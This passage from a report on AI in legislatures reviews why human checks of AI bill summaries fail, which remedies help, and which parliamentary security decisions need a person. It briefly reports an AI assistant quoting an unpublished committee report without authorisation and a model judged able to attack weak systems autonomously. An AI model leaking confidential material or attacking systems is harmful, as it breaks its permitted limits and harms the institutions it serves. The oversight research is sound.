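**The reviewer has time.** If the clerk has six hours to review all forty summaries, each gets nine minutes. If each summary makes 15 factual claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, a full review takes half an hour per summary, or 20 hours for all forty. The clerk can check 12 summaries properly or about four claims in each of the forty. Either way, more than two thirds of the claims go unchecked. It would be more honest to mark 12 summaries as checked and 28 as unchecked than to mark all forty as reviewed. Setting a maximum workload per shift,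 as the EDPS checklist suggests, would have exposed this problem in advance.

The new member could spend half an hour on one important summary, but not on every paper on the agenda. The member facing the vote can't realistically read the whole bill, because 900 pages at two minutes a page would take 30 hours. Searching the bill for a few important words would help, but it wouldn't reveal an exemption that the member had no reason to look for.

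**The reviewer has knowledge.** The clerk probably knows enough. The new member may not know that a duty to "have regard to" guidance is weaker than a duty to follow it, and so wouldn't notice if a summary confused the two. But a new member who used to be a nurse might notice a mistake about hospital staffing that the clerk would miss. The experienced member may know the subject well but can't know what this bill does about it, and has no colleague to ask.

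**The reviewer has access to the sources.** The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of data protection authorities, resolved that people overseeing AI decisions need all the information relevant to the decision. The clerk has the bill, its annexes and the agreed amendments. The new member can download the bill from the website but may not realise that this version is out of date.

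The third member may have the full text but no time to use it, so in practice the summary is the only source. Reading the summary carefully can reveal a contradiction or an absurd number, but not a plausible false statement. If fifty colleagues read the same summary and find nothing wrong, they add almost no evidence that it is accurate.

**The reviewer has a reason to doubt the output.** The improved tool makes a material error in 2% of summaries, so there is a 45% chance that all forty of the clerk's summaries are correct (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). After thirty correct summaries, it is hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that as AI errors become rarer, organisations have to pay people much more to stay vigilant.

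A new member may never have seen the tool fail. A member about to vote on a bill that nobody has read has the best reason to be suspicious of the AI summary. But hearing the same points from several colleagues can feel like confirmation, even if they all took them from that summary.

**The reviewer has authority to reject the output.** The clerk can correct a clause number but may not be able to tell a committee that 28 summaries will be late. Even reviewers with formal authority can find it hard to use. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but some managers discouraged or prohibited this, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The advisers also had too much work and too little training. The algorithm made decisions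 about individuals, which a bill summary does not, but the clerk faces similar pressures.

Nobody can make the new member use an AI summary, but without staff, the member may otherwise have to attend the meeting unprepared. The third member can also reject the summary, but the vote will still go ahead. That member could vote against the bill, abstain or ask for a delay, but each option has political drawbacks and may be unfair to a good bill.

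Even these five premises leave out the reviewer's motives. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) includes "fitting intentions" among its conditions for effective oversight, meaning that the overseer wants to do what the role requires. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, management targets rewarded staff for issuing many notices rather than accurate ones, according to the EDPS. A member who likes a summary's account of an opponent's bill has a similar reason not to check the summary carefully.

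The output may still be unsafe even if every premise is true. The reviewer of the original 200 summaries might have had plenty of time, expertise and authority, yet 17 summaries still went out with errors. The EDPS advises organisations not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. A legislature whose tool gets one summary in ten wrong should probably fix or replace the tool before hiring a second reviewer.

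## How well people catch AI errors, and what helps

People often accept wrong advice from AI, even when they have the expertise to reach the right answer alone. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, law students and members of the public. In the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) tested AI-written bill summaries and found that fewer than 3% were good enough to use.

### Early studies of automation bias

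Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that attention is limited, so a person with several things to watch gives less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling. A clerk with forty summaries to approve is in that position, and a reminder to be careful doesn't increase the amount of attention the clerk has.

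Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong AI suggestions affected 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

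A senior parliamentary lawyer would therefore probably be less likely than a new aide to accept a wrong summary, but would still accept some. The comparison with mammograms is limited because reading a mammogram means judging an image, while someone reading a summary can check it against the text of the bill.

Public officials did better in some respects. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments, the last of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This should concern legislatures, because an aide who dislikes a bill may be quick to believe a summary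 that makes it look bad. But the advice in these experiments was only a prediction, and a chatbot's fluent paragraphs may be more persuasive.

### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

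Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

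Like legislative staff, these doctors had professional knowledge, a deadline and a free choice about whether to use the tool. But they had no document that settled the answer. An aide might do better than the doctors by checking the bill, but could easily do worse without opening it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice.

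Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave did include that comparison in *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, published in January 2026. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer, and an AI assistant secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. Participants accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

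On those figures, if the assistant is right with probability *p*, relying on it changes accuracy by an average of 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*), which is positive once *p* exceeds just 37.5%. Current models are right far more often than that on most office tasks, so staff who rely on them will usually be right and will see little reason to stop. However, the formula treats every answer as equally important, and some errors do much more harm than others. The participants also had little at stake, and they were solving puzzles in their heads rather than checking a text. The effect on confidence probably matters most for legislatures, because an aide who is sure of a wrong point will pass it on without a caveat.

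Legal research is closer to what legislative staff do. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran a trial with about 100 law students, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes. The students first had up to 75 minutes to write a memo setting out a legal rule from five sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then worked without AI to answer questions about the rule and write a second memo applying it to new facts. They then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

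According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the students who used AI for the first memo wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. They also did better on the second memo, which everyone wrote without AI. This surprised the researchers, who had expected early AI use to weaken understanding. At the revision stage, students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse by accepting AI's changes.

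For a research service, that last result suggests that AI may help least when an experienced analyst asks it to polish an already good briefing in the twenty minutes before the deadline.

In an earlier trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), law students completed six legal tasks using an AI tool that retrieved legal sources, a reasoning model called o1-preview, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. According to the paper's research summary, work done with the retrieval tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. People evidently introduce some false material without AI, so a fair test of AI has to count the errors in unaided work too.

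Of these trials, the two with law students are the most relevant to a parliamentary research service, where staff also write memos from a few sources under time pressure. But the researchers planted no errors, so the results measure the quality of the finished work, not how many AI mistakes the students noticed. All the models in these trials are now outdated. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, which improves the average memo but can make the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

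### The Congressional Research Service's bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes summaries of bills for Congress and has a backlog. In 2024 its interim director, Robert Newlen, told a House panel that the agency was "very excited" about developing five AI models to help, according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

CRS director Karen Donfried testified on 25 June 2026 that the agency had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards* (2026). The models produced 3,000 summaries, according to Legis1, so fewer than 90 passed. That is an average of about three summaries per bill, so not every model summarised every bill.

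A summary had to meet all the standards to pass, so one that stated every fact correctly could still fail for dwelling on a minor clause or using a loaded word. The 97% failure rate is therefore not the share of summaries that contained falsehoods, and it doesn't show which standard they failed most often. If most failures were of relevance, better instructions to the model might fix many of them, but if most were of accuracy, staff would have to check every line.

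The figure also combines models from a two-year period in which AI improved quickly, so the newest model probably did better than the average. It has no human benchmark. CRS analysts revise each other's drafts, and some of their first drafts might fail the same test. A pass rate also treats a summary that needs one word changed the same as one that can't be fixed. To learn whether AI would reduce the backlog, the agency needs to compare the time an analyst takes to bring an AI draft up to standard with the time it takes to write a summary from scratch.

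Donfried told members that she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models" to produce analysis for them and would rather they came to her staff, according to the Committee on House Administration. The CRS has since divided summary writing into steps to see where AI could help. One of the first steps is identifying which bills are going to the floor so that analysts can start with those. This is a sensible use of AI because an analyst can check the tool's list against the floor schedule in a few minutes and a mistake does little harm.

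The agency asked for another $1.6 million a year to hire five specialists and pay for a confidential model that it might train on legislative data. In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, it planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The comparison covers newer tools, so its pass rate could be very different.

At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, called an AI tool built by Representative Keith Self's office "early proof" that AI can help members with legislative analysis. The tool summarises bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts regulatory impact statements for less than a dollar a run, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*. The low price doesn't show that the tool works well. Self's office could test that by having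 someone grade a few dozen of the tool's summaries against the four CRS standards.

Other parliaments' results on transcription are similar to those of the CRS test. Canada's House of Commons got its first drafts sooner, though its editors still had a lot of work to do. The AI was fast in both places, but the time it saved depended on how much work people had to do to make its output publishable.

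### Warnings, training and feedback

A general warning is one of the easiest remedies to provide, but also one of the weakest. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to false output. In one, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but the specific false claims influenced them just as much. The pop-up that tells Australian parliamentary staff to check AI results carefully is also a general warning.

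Warnings that describe where an AI system tends to fail look more promising. People who received them caught more of the system's errors in three different kinds of task. A legislature could tell staff, for example, that its summary tool often drops exemptions and confuses the date a law passes with the date it takes effect. It would first have to record the tool's errors for a few months, and it would have to update the warning whenever the supplier changed the model. The warning might also draw attention away from errors it doesn't mention.

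In the Pakistani trial, planted errors still misled some doctors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

Training could include examples of the tool's mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates people had just seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have doubted their own instructions to the tool, which would lower all the bids. Still, bids fell by only six cents between the best and worst groups, much less than the 20 cents that the tool's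 record justified. The experiment measured willingness to use AI, and a clerk who uses a tool less won't necessarily check it better.

Feedback and rewards together help more. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the other participants rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The researchers tested the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped more.

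Payment alone may do little to help people catch AI errors. In another 2026 experiment, researchers gave participants a model chosen because it was usually wrong. Paying participants raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without AI scored 27%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

Legislatures can give aides immediate feedback in training by having them check summaries of old bills that contain known errors. They can't do this in daily work, when nobody yet knows whether a summary is right. An hour of this practice would probably teach staff more than an hour of slides about hallucinations, but Shaw and Nave's participants got their feedback during the task, so the benefit might fade once the feedback stops.

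### Explanations, citations and confidence ratings

Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI's answers, whether those answers are right or wrong, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. In one of the experiments they reviewed, people who received explanations also asked fewer follow-up questions.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either with no AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

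| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% | 5.0 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 63% to 80% | 2.5 points higher, possibly by chance |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12.2 points higher |

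Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. Their figures only weakly support this, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way. The advantage remained in one analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but disappeared in another limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. That second analysis left out many of the cases where AI made a difference.

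The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because seeing alternatives seems likely to make readers think. An aide who asks a chatbot for the three most likely readings of clause 87 may likewise just take the first.

The evidence for linked citations is stronger. Blanchard and colleagues found that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, and they suggest this is because sources make checking easier. People also seem to defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. If each sentence of a summary links to the clause it describes, an aide can check it in seconds instead of searching 120 pages.

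A summary can link to the right clause and still misstate it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools produced hallucinated content more than 17% of the time, even though they retrieved real sources. Links also can't reveal omissions, because they are attached only to what the summary includes. The deposition project therefore aims to show reviewers both unsupported claims and missing facts. For bills, software could list every clause and mark those the summary doesn't mention. The aide would then see that clause 87 was missing and could decide whether it mattered.

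A confidence rating helps only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong, and asking a chatbot how sure it is may not produce such a rating. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested three AI tools on Indian contract law. Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence 31.7% of the time, Perplexity 15.0% and ChatGPT 6.7%. Parliamentary researchers especially need a rating to flag outdated law, but Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10 even though it often applied rules that the legislature had since amended.

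Showing people ratings from other models worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

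The traffic light is probably the most useful idea here for a busy legislature, because it takes a second to read and directs attention to the cases that need it. But the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the test score. The researchers also chose which errors to plant, and other models might not catch the mistakes that AI makes naturally. If all three had learned the same outdated statute, they could give a wrong summary a green light, and the aide would then have even less reason to open the bill.

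### Thinking first, second reviewers and smaller workloads

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to do this in nutrition decisions, including asking participants to decide first and making them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

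The Minnesota trial gives some reason to doubt that working unaided first helps people catch AI errors. Students who wrote the first memo without AI did worse on the second than those who had used it, so working through the sources alone didn't give them a better grasp of the law. And some students who had formed a good view of their own still changed it for the worse when they revised with AI.

The main objection in a legislature is that an aide who must write a summary before reading the AI's saves no time. The aide could instead spend five minutes with the bill, noting who gains powers, what it costs and when it takes effect, and then check the AI's summary against those notes. This would catch a wrong start date, but not an exemption that both the aide and the AI missed.

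A second reviewer helps most if the two people work independently. If one reviewer misses eight of 20 errors, an equally good reviewer working independently should miss about three of those eight. In practice, the second reviewer may find the same errors hard to see, or may skim after seeing the first reviewer's initials. Giving the second reviewer an unmarked copy would prevent the skimming, but the second review would still double the reviewing time.

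Software can act as a cheaper second reviewer for some errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in the citations of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five AI models to find them. The best, GPT-5, found 84.4% when it could search for the cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are genuine, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about 41% of its alarms were genuine:

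0.55 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55) ≈ 0.41.

A clerk would therefore check about five alarms to find two real errors. That may be worthwhile for a committee report that quotes 50 sources, but the clerk might start ignoring the alarms after a week of false ones. All the models struggled with subtle errors, including ones a tired person would also miss. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may give fewer false alarms.

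Limiting how many summaries each person reviews directly addresses the shortage of attention. When Shaw and Nave put participants under time pressure, accuracy generally fell and people kept relying on the AI. Bednar and colleagues advise lawyers not to use AI when they are mentally tired or working to an artificially tight deadline. Legislative staff would find this advice hard to follow in the last week of a session, when they most want AI's help.

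A limit means some bills will go without a reviewed summary. If the office sends out unreviewed summaries marked as unchecked, the label has to stay with the text when somebody pastes it into an email.

Staff and members tend to dislike the effective remedies because they use AI to save effort, and thinking first or opening the source puts some of that effort back. They also don't see the benefit, because nobody notices an error that never reached a member. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who searched with a language model were more satisfied than those who used ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. A legislature that chooses its tools by asking staff which they like best could therefore pick the one that lets the most mistakes through. Busy offices are more likely to keep using traffic lights and links to clauses, which make checking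 quicker.

### The cost of doing without AI

A legislature that refuses AI doesn't get careful human analysis in its place just by refusing it. Members have introduced more than 15,000 bills in the current US Congress, according to Legis1, and the Congressional Research Service can't keep up with the summaries. In the Washington Examiner, a Senate committee staffer described using ChatGPT to get through agency reports of 40 or 50 pages.

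Without that help, the staffer might read the agency's press release or phone a lobbyist who has read the whole report. Both are quick, and what they say is usually accurate, but the agency and the lobbyist choose what to leave out. A ministry's note on its own bill is unlikely to draw attention to the clause that weakens parliamentary scrutiny. AI models can be biased too, and some members at the CRS hearing worried about partisan answers. Even so, a model usually omits a clause by mistake, not on purpose as a lobbyist might.

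The argument is strongest for small legislatures. A parliament with one researcher for four committees faces ministries with hundreds of officials. If that researcher asks an AI tool which clauses the ministry's note leaves out, most wrong answers do little damage, because the researcher will read each clause on the list and notice the mistake. A missed clause leaves the researcher no worse off than without the tool, as long as they don't treat the list as complete.

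### Whether the extra capacity is real

The reply is that an office that sends out forty unchecked summaries has produced more paper without understanding more bills. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for lawyers who must review AI drafts. A lawyer with no evidence of where a tool tends to fail must either check everything, which can use up the time the tool saved, or check selectively and risk missing errors. The lawyer can then certify that a review took place without anyone knowing whether it worked.

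Using AI to save time in one office may also create work for another. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes the pressure on the lawyers who turn members' ideas into legal text. An aide who drafts a bill with AI in ten minutes saves a morning, but a drafting lawyer may then spend a day working out what the bill was meant to do.

Managers could also take the savings from AI by cutting staff. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) argues that austerity is driving public agencies to adopt language models in the hope of doing more with fewer resources. If a legislature buys an AI tool and then cuts two research posts, it loses the people who would have caught the tool's mistakes. It may also have replaced some of its dependence on lobbyists with dependence on an AI company.

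Both sides can be right about different offices. Suppose an office has 20 hours a week for analysing bills. If an unaided summary takes two hours, the office can produce ten. If AI drafts a summary in five minutes and a proper check takes 30, it can produce 34. If nobody checks the drafts, it can produce 240. The increase from ten to 34 is real capacity, as long as the check catches the errors that matter. The additional 206 summaries from skipping the check are illusory capacity. If checking and correcting a draft takes 115 minutes, the office can produce only ten summaries, the same as without AI.

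The time needed for a proper check is therefore the most important thing to measure. A legislature could randomly divide a few dozen bills between analysts who work alone and analysts who correct AI drafts. Experts who don't know how each summary was produced would count the serious errors and omissions, and the analysts would record all their time, including any spent on later corrections. The trials with law students come closest to this design. Students with AI produced better work in less time, which favours the capacity argument, but each task lasted little more than an hour and nobody else had to use the results.

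A parliament with hardly any analysts needs more than a comparison with unaided analysts' work. The same experts should also grade the documents its members would otherwise have read, such as the ministry's note and the lobbyists' briefings. If checked AI summaries contain fewer serious errors and omissions than those documents, AI has made the parliament more independent. If they contain more, or if the parliament can't spare anyone to check them, members would be better off with the ministry's note and a researcher who knows which clauses the note tends to leave out.

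## Which security decisions need a person

Security software can act on its own mistakes, for instance by locking a member out of a parliamentary account, whereas a wrong bill summary does no harm until somebody relies on it. Fitsilis and colleagues would leave critical security judgments to people, and the IPU would match the type of supervision to the risk. Each legislature still has to work out which decisions software may make before a person reviews them and which must wait for a person.

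### How security services use AI

The clearest examples in legislatures come from cyber defence, where the Dutch upper house and Slovenia's National Assembly use tools that look for unusual activity or attacks. Writing about cyber defence in general, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, says AI can spot unusual network activity and respond in real time, flag AI-written phishing emails, and summarise incidents for security staff and recommend responses.

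In *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*, the US Senate's chief law enforcement officer reports that the Senate has put security monitoring tools on all its computers and servers (Hemingway, 2026). She does not describe them as AI, though many commercial products of this kind use machine learning. When attackers successfully targeted other parts of the legislative branch over the past year, her staff searched the Senate's logs, notified affected offices and wrote new detection rules.

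Parliamentary police say less about AI. The U.S. Capitol Police, which protects Congress, investigated 14,938 concerning statements, behaviours and communications in 2025, up 58% from 9,474 in 2024 (*USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025*, 2026). The force's chief described a new operations centre and a new case management system in *Formal Statement of Michael G. Sullivan* (2026) but named no AI tool.

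Agencies outside Congress are more open about their use of AI. The Secret Service's chief information officer said that AI can help the agency investigate and monitor threats and connect seemingly unrelated information (Graham, 2026, *AI offers Secret Service unique mission enhancements, official says*). The FBI's deputy director described a similar purpose (CBS News, *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*). Officials' accounts of their own tools are weak evidence that the tools work. The Capitol Police may also use AI without disclosing it, since police forces seldom publicise their methods. If so, members of Congress can't tell whether a person or a program first assessed a threat against them.

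The UK Parliament's digital service is making MPs more aware of optional filters for abusive email and studying whether it could add warning banners to messages that may contain abuse, according to a letter to the Speaker's Conference, a Commons committee on the security of MPs and elections. The letter doesn't mention AI, but classifying messages as abusive or not is a typical use of it.

### Three models of supervision

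Suppose someone logs in to a researcher's account at 3 am from a country the researcher has never visited. The IPU describes three ways for people to supervise how security software responds.

Under the human-in-the-loop model, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, the software proposes suspending an account, and a security officer agrees or refuses. This gives people the most control over each case, but if the officer is asleep, an intruder can keep reading the account's contents.

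Under the human-on-the-loop model, the software suspends the account at once, while a person monitors the software and can intervene. That person can intervene only while on duty. The same limit applies to Hemingway's analysts, who look for threats to senators rather than network intruders. She asked for four more staff, which would let their office resume weekend cover and stay open until 9 pm on weekdays. The Senate sat past 6 pm on 119 days in 2025.

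Under the human-in-command model, people decide whether, where and on what terms to use the software. Someone would have decided months earlier whether it could suspend accounts, whose, and for how long. The IPU defines this role broadly, to include a system's legal, social and ethical effects, and suggests that it can extend to gathering public feedback. The IPU lists this as a separate model, but a legislature needs somebody in command whichever of the other two it uses, because otherwise the supplier makes many of these decisions through its default settings.

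Often the software only supplies information and a person decides what to do with it, as when an officer reads an AI summary of a threatening letter. It is reasonable to call this human-in-the-loop because nothing happens until the officer acts, although the officer can still act on a false summary.

### Matching decisions to models

Four considerations help decide how much freedom software should have: how quickly someone must act, whether they can undo the action, how it affects people's rights, and whether it could stop the legislature from sitting. The table applies them to a legislature's main security decisions. Its assignments are a starting point. For example, a chamber whose members vote by phone would have to be stricter about accounts than one whose members vote by walking through a lobby.

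| Decision | Time to act | Can staff undo it? | Effect on rights | Effect on sittings | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a researcher's account | Seconds or minutes | Yes | Small if brief | Small | On-the-loop |
| Suspend a member's account | Seconds or minutes | Not if the member misses a vote or deadline | Large | Possibly large | In-the-loop |
| Isolate one staff laptop | Seconds | Yes | Small | Small | On-the-loop |
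| Isolate the chamber's network | Minutes | Partly | Affects every member | Could stop a sitting | In-the-loop |
| Refuse a visitor | Minutes | Not if the visitor misses the hearing | Large | Usually small | In-the-loop |
| Act on a threat to a member | Minutes to days | Extra protection, yes; an arrest, no | Large | Possibly large | In-the-loop |
| Evacuate the chamber | Seconds or minutes | Partly | Moderate | Stops the sitting | In-the-loop |
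| Release a confidential paper | Hours or days | No | Possibly large | Usually small | In-the-loop |
| Give software power over any of these | Weeks | Yes, by withdrawing it | Depends on the power | Depends on the power | In-command |

For a member's account, the software could still immediately end the suspicious session and ask for a fresh login, which would stop many intruders and delay a genuine user by a minute. A person would need to decide whether to disable the account.

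Isolating the chamber's network could help an attacker. If the software disconnects the network whenever it detects a certain pattern of traffic, anyone who can imitate that pattern can stop an electronic vote without breaking into any system. A human officer might notice that the alarm went off two minutes before a close vote and look for another explanation.

Decisions about visitors are harder to classify because most checks at the door are routine. In the UK, Parliament's security department and Black Rod's office, which serves the House of Lords, ban visitors based on the risk they pose. The Speaker's Conference also wants a system that checks visitors' identities, so that someone under a court order to stay away from an MP can't use a visit to approach that MP. Software can easily compare names with a list, but two people can share a name, and a person who must avoid one MP may have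 legitimate business with another. The conference recommended that sentencing guidance give constituents under such orders another way to be represented, such as passing messages through an intermediary, which an automatic refusal at the door would not provide.

Face recognition has the same problem on a larger scale. In a six-month London police pilot, cameras compared the faces of more than 470,000 people with a watchlist. Police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Officers on the ground identified the people the system matched. Critics cite a man police wrongly arrested after a match, so having an officer present doesn't prevent every mistake.

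About 2.4 million people entered the US Senate's office buildings in 2025. If a face recognition system wrongly matched one in 10,000 of them, it would produce about 240 false matches a year. An automatic gate would turn all those people away. An officer who asked for identification could probably clear most of them in a few minutes each, if the officer treated the match as a reason to check rather than as proof.

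Police can respond to a threat by protecting the member or confronting the suspect. They can put a guard outside the member's home on thin evidence, because a guard is easy to withdraw, but they need much better evidence to search the suspect's home. An AI alert could justify an urgent call to the duty officer and perhaps a guard, but it should not be enough for a search.

Ordinary fire alarms start an evacuation automatically, but a report of gunfire may call for locking the doors instead, and the wrong choice could send members towards the attacker. The Senate activated a new audible warning system in April 2026 and has distributed more than 1,500 receivers, so a mistaken order could reach staff across the institution almost at once. An AI gunshot detector could alert the control room within a second, and an officer watching the cameras could then choose between evacuation and lockdown.

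Releasing a confidential paper is the easiest decision to assign to a person, because it is rarely urgent and cannot be undone. But a release can be hard to notice. If an AI assistant quotes an unpublished committee report when answering a question from another office, it has released part of the report without anyone deciding to. A person therefore has to decide beforehand which files the assistant can read.

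### Why a person should decide

A legislature can hold a person accountable for a security decision. If an officer turns away a journalist, the legislature can ask its security director why, and dismiss the director if the answer is bad enough. It can't hold a classifier accountable in this way. The supplier could send an engineer to explain how the model works in general, but the engineer may not know why it rejected a particular journalist.

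Caseworkers may also have information that the software lacks. A message that someone will be at the member's office on Friday with a hammer looks alarming, unless the caseworker knows that the sender is coming to mend the door. A third polite letter about the member's route home contains no threatening words, but a caseworker who remembers the first two may call the police. Personal knowledge can also mislead, because a caseworker who finds a constituent tiresome may be too quick or too slow to see a threat. Software can help by applying the same test to every message, even if a person makes the final decision.

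In a legislature, a security tool could also exclude an elected member. Legislatures normally have procedures for suspending a member, often with a vote of the house. If members submit amendments and questions online, suspending a member's account can keep them out of the proceedings without any of those procedures. Members also do many things that security software can flag as suspicious, such as travelling at short notice, logging in late at night, letting staff use their accounts and corresponding with dissidents abroad.

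The supplier could also exclude a member, by changing its detection rules in an overnight update, cutting off a customer in a contract dispute or obeying an order from its own government. According to POST, large US technology companies account for about two thirds of the European cloud market, so for many European parliaments that government would be a foreign one.

Requiring a human decision doesn't remove this danger. A security chief who owes the job to the majority party could suspend an opposition member's account on a pretext, such as an AI alert. A legislature could require a second approval, from someone the other parties accept, before a member's account is suspended. It could also tell the member immediately and provide a clean laptop with a temporary account. The laptop is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it lets the member keep working even when a criminal has stolen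 the password and the suspension is justified.

### Attacks that move faster than people

Waiting for approval can increase the damage from a cyberattack. Suppose malicious software encrypts 1,000 files a minute. It will encrypt about 83 files if the defence software isolates the infected laptop in five seconds, but 12,000 if a duty officer needs 12 minutes to wake up, log in and approve the isolation.

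AI is likely to make this worse. According to POST, the UK government's AI Security Institute judged in April 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended systems. Newer models can probably do more. A rule that a person must approve every response to an attack could therefore leave a legislature undefended at night and during recesses.

People can authorise narrow, reversible actions in advance and review them afterwards. For example, they might let security software disconnect up to ten staff laptops from the network in any hour, but not the voting system, the emergency phones or members' devices. The software would have to alert the duty officer at once, and a manager would review every disconnection by the end of the next working day.

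This arguably satisfies the WFD guideline, because a person has decided what should happen in a type of case, though not in each one. Whoever signed the authorisation is responsible for the results. If the product arrived with automatic isolation switched on and so nobody signed an authorisation, the legislature can't claim that a person made the decision.

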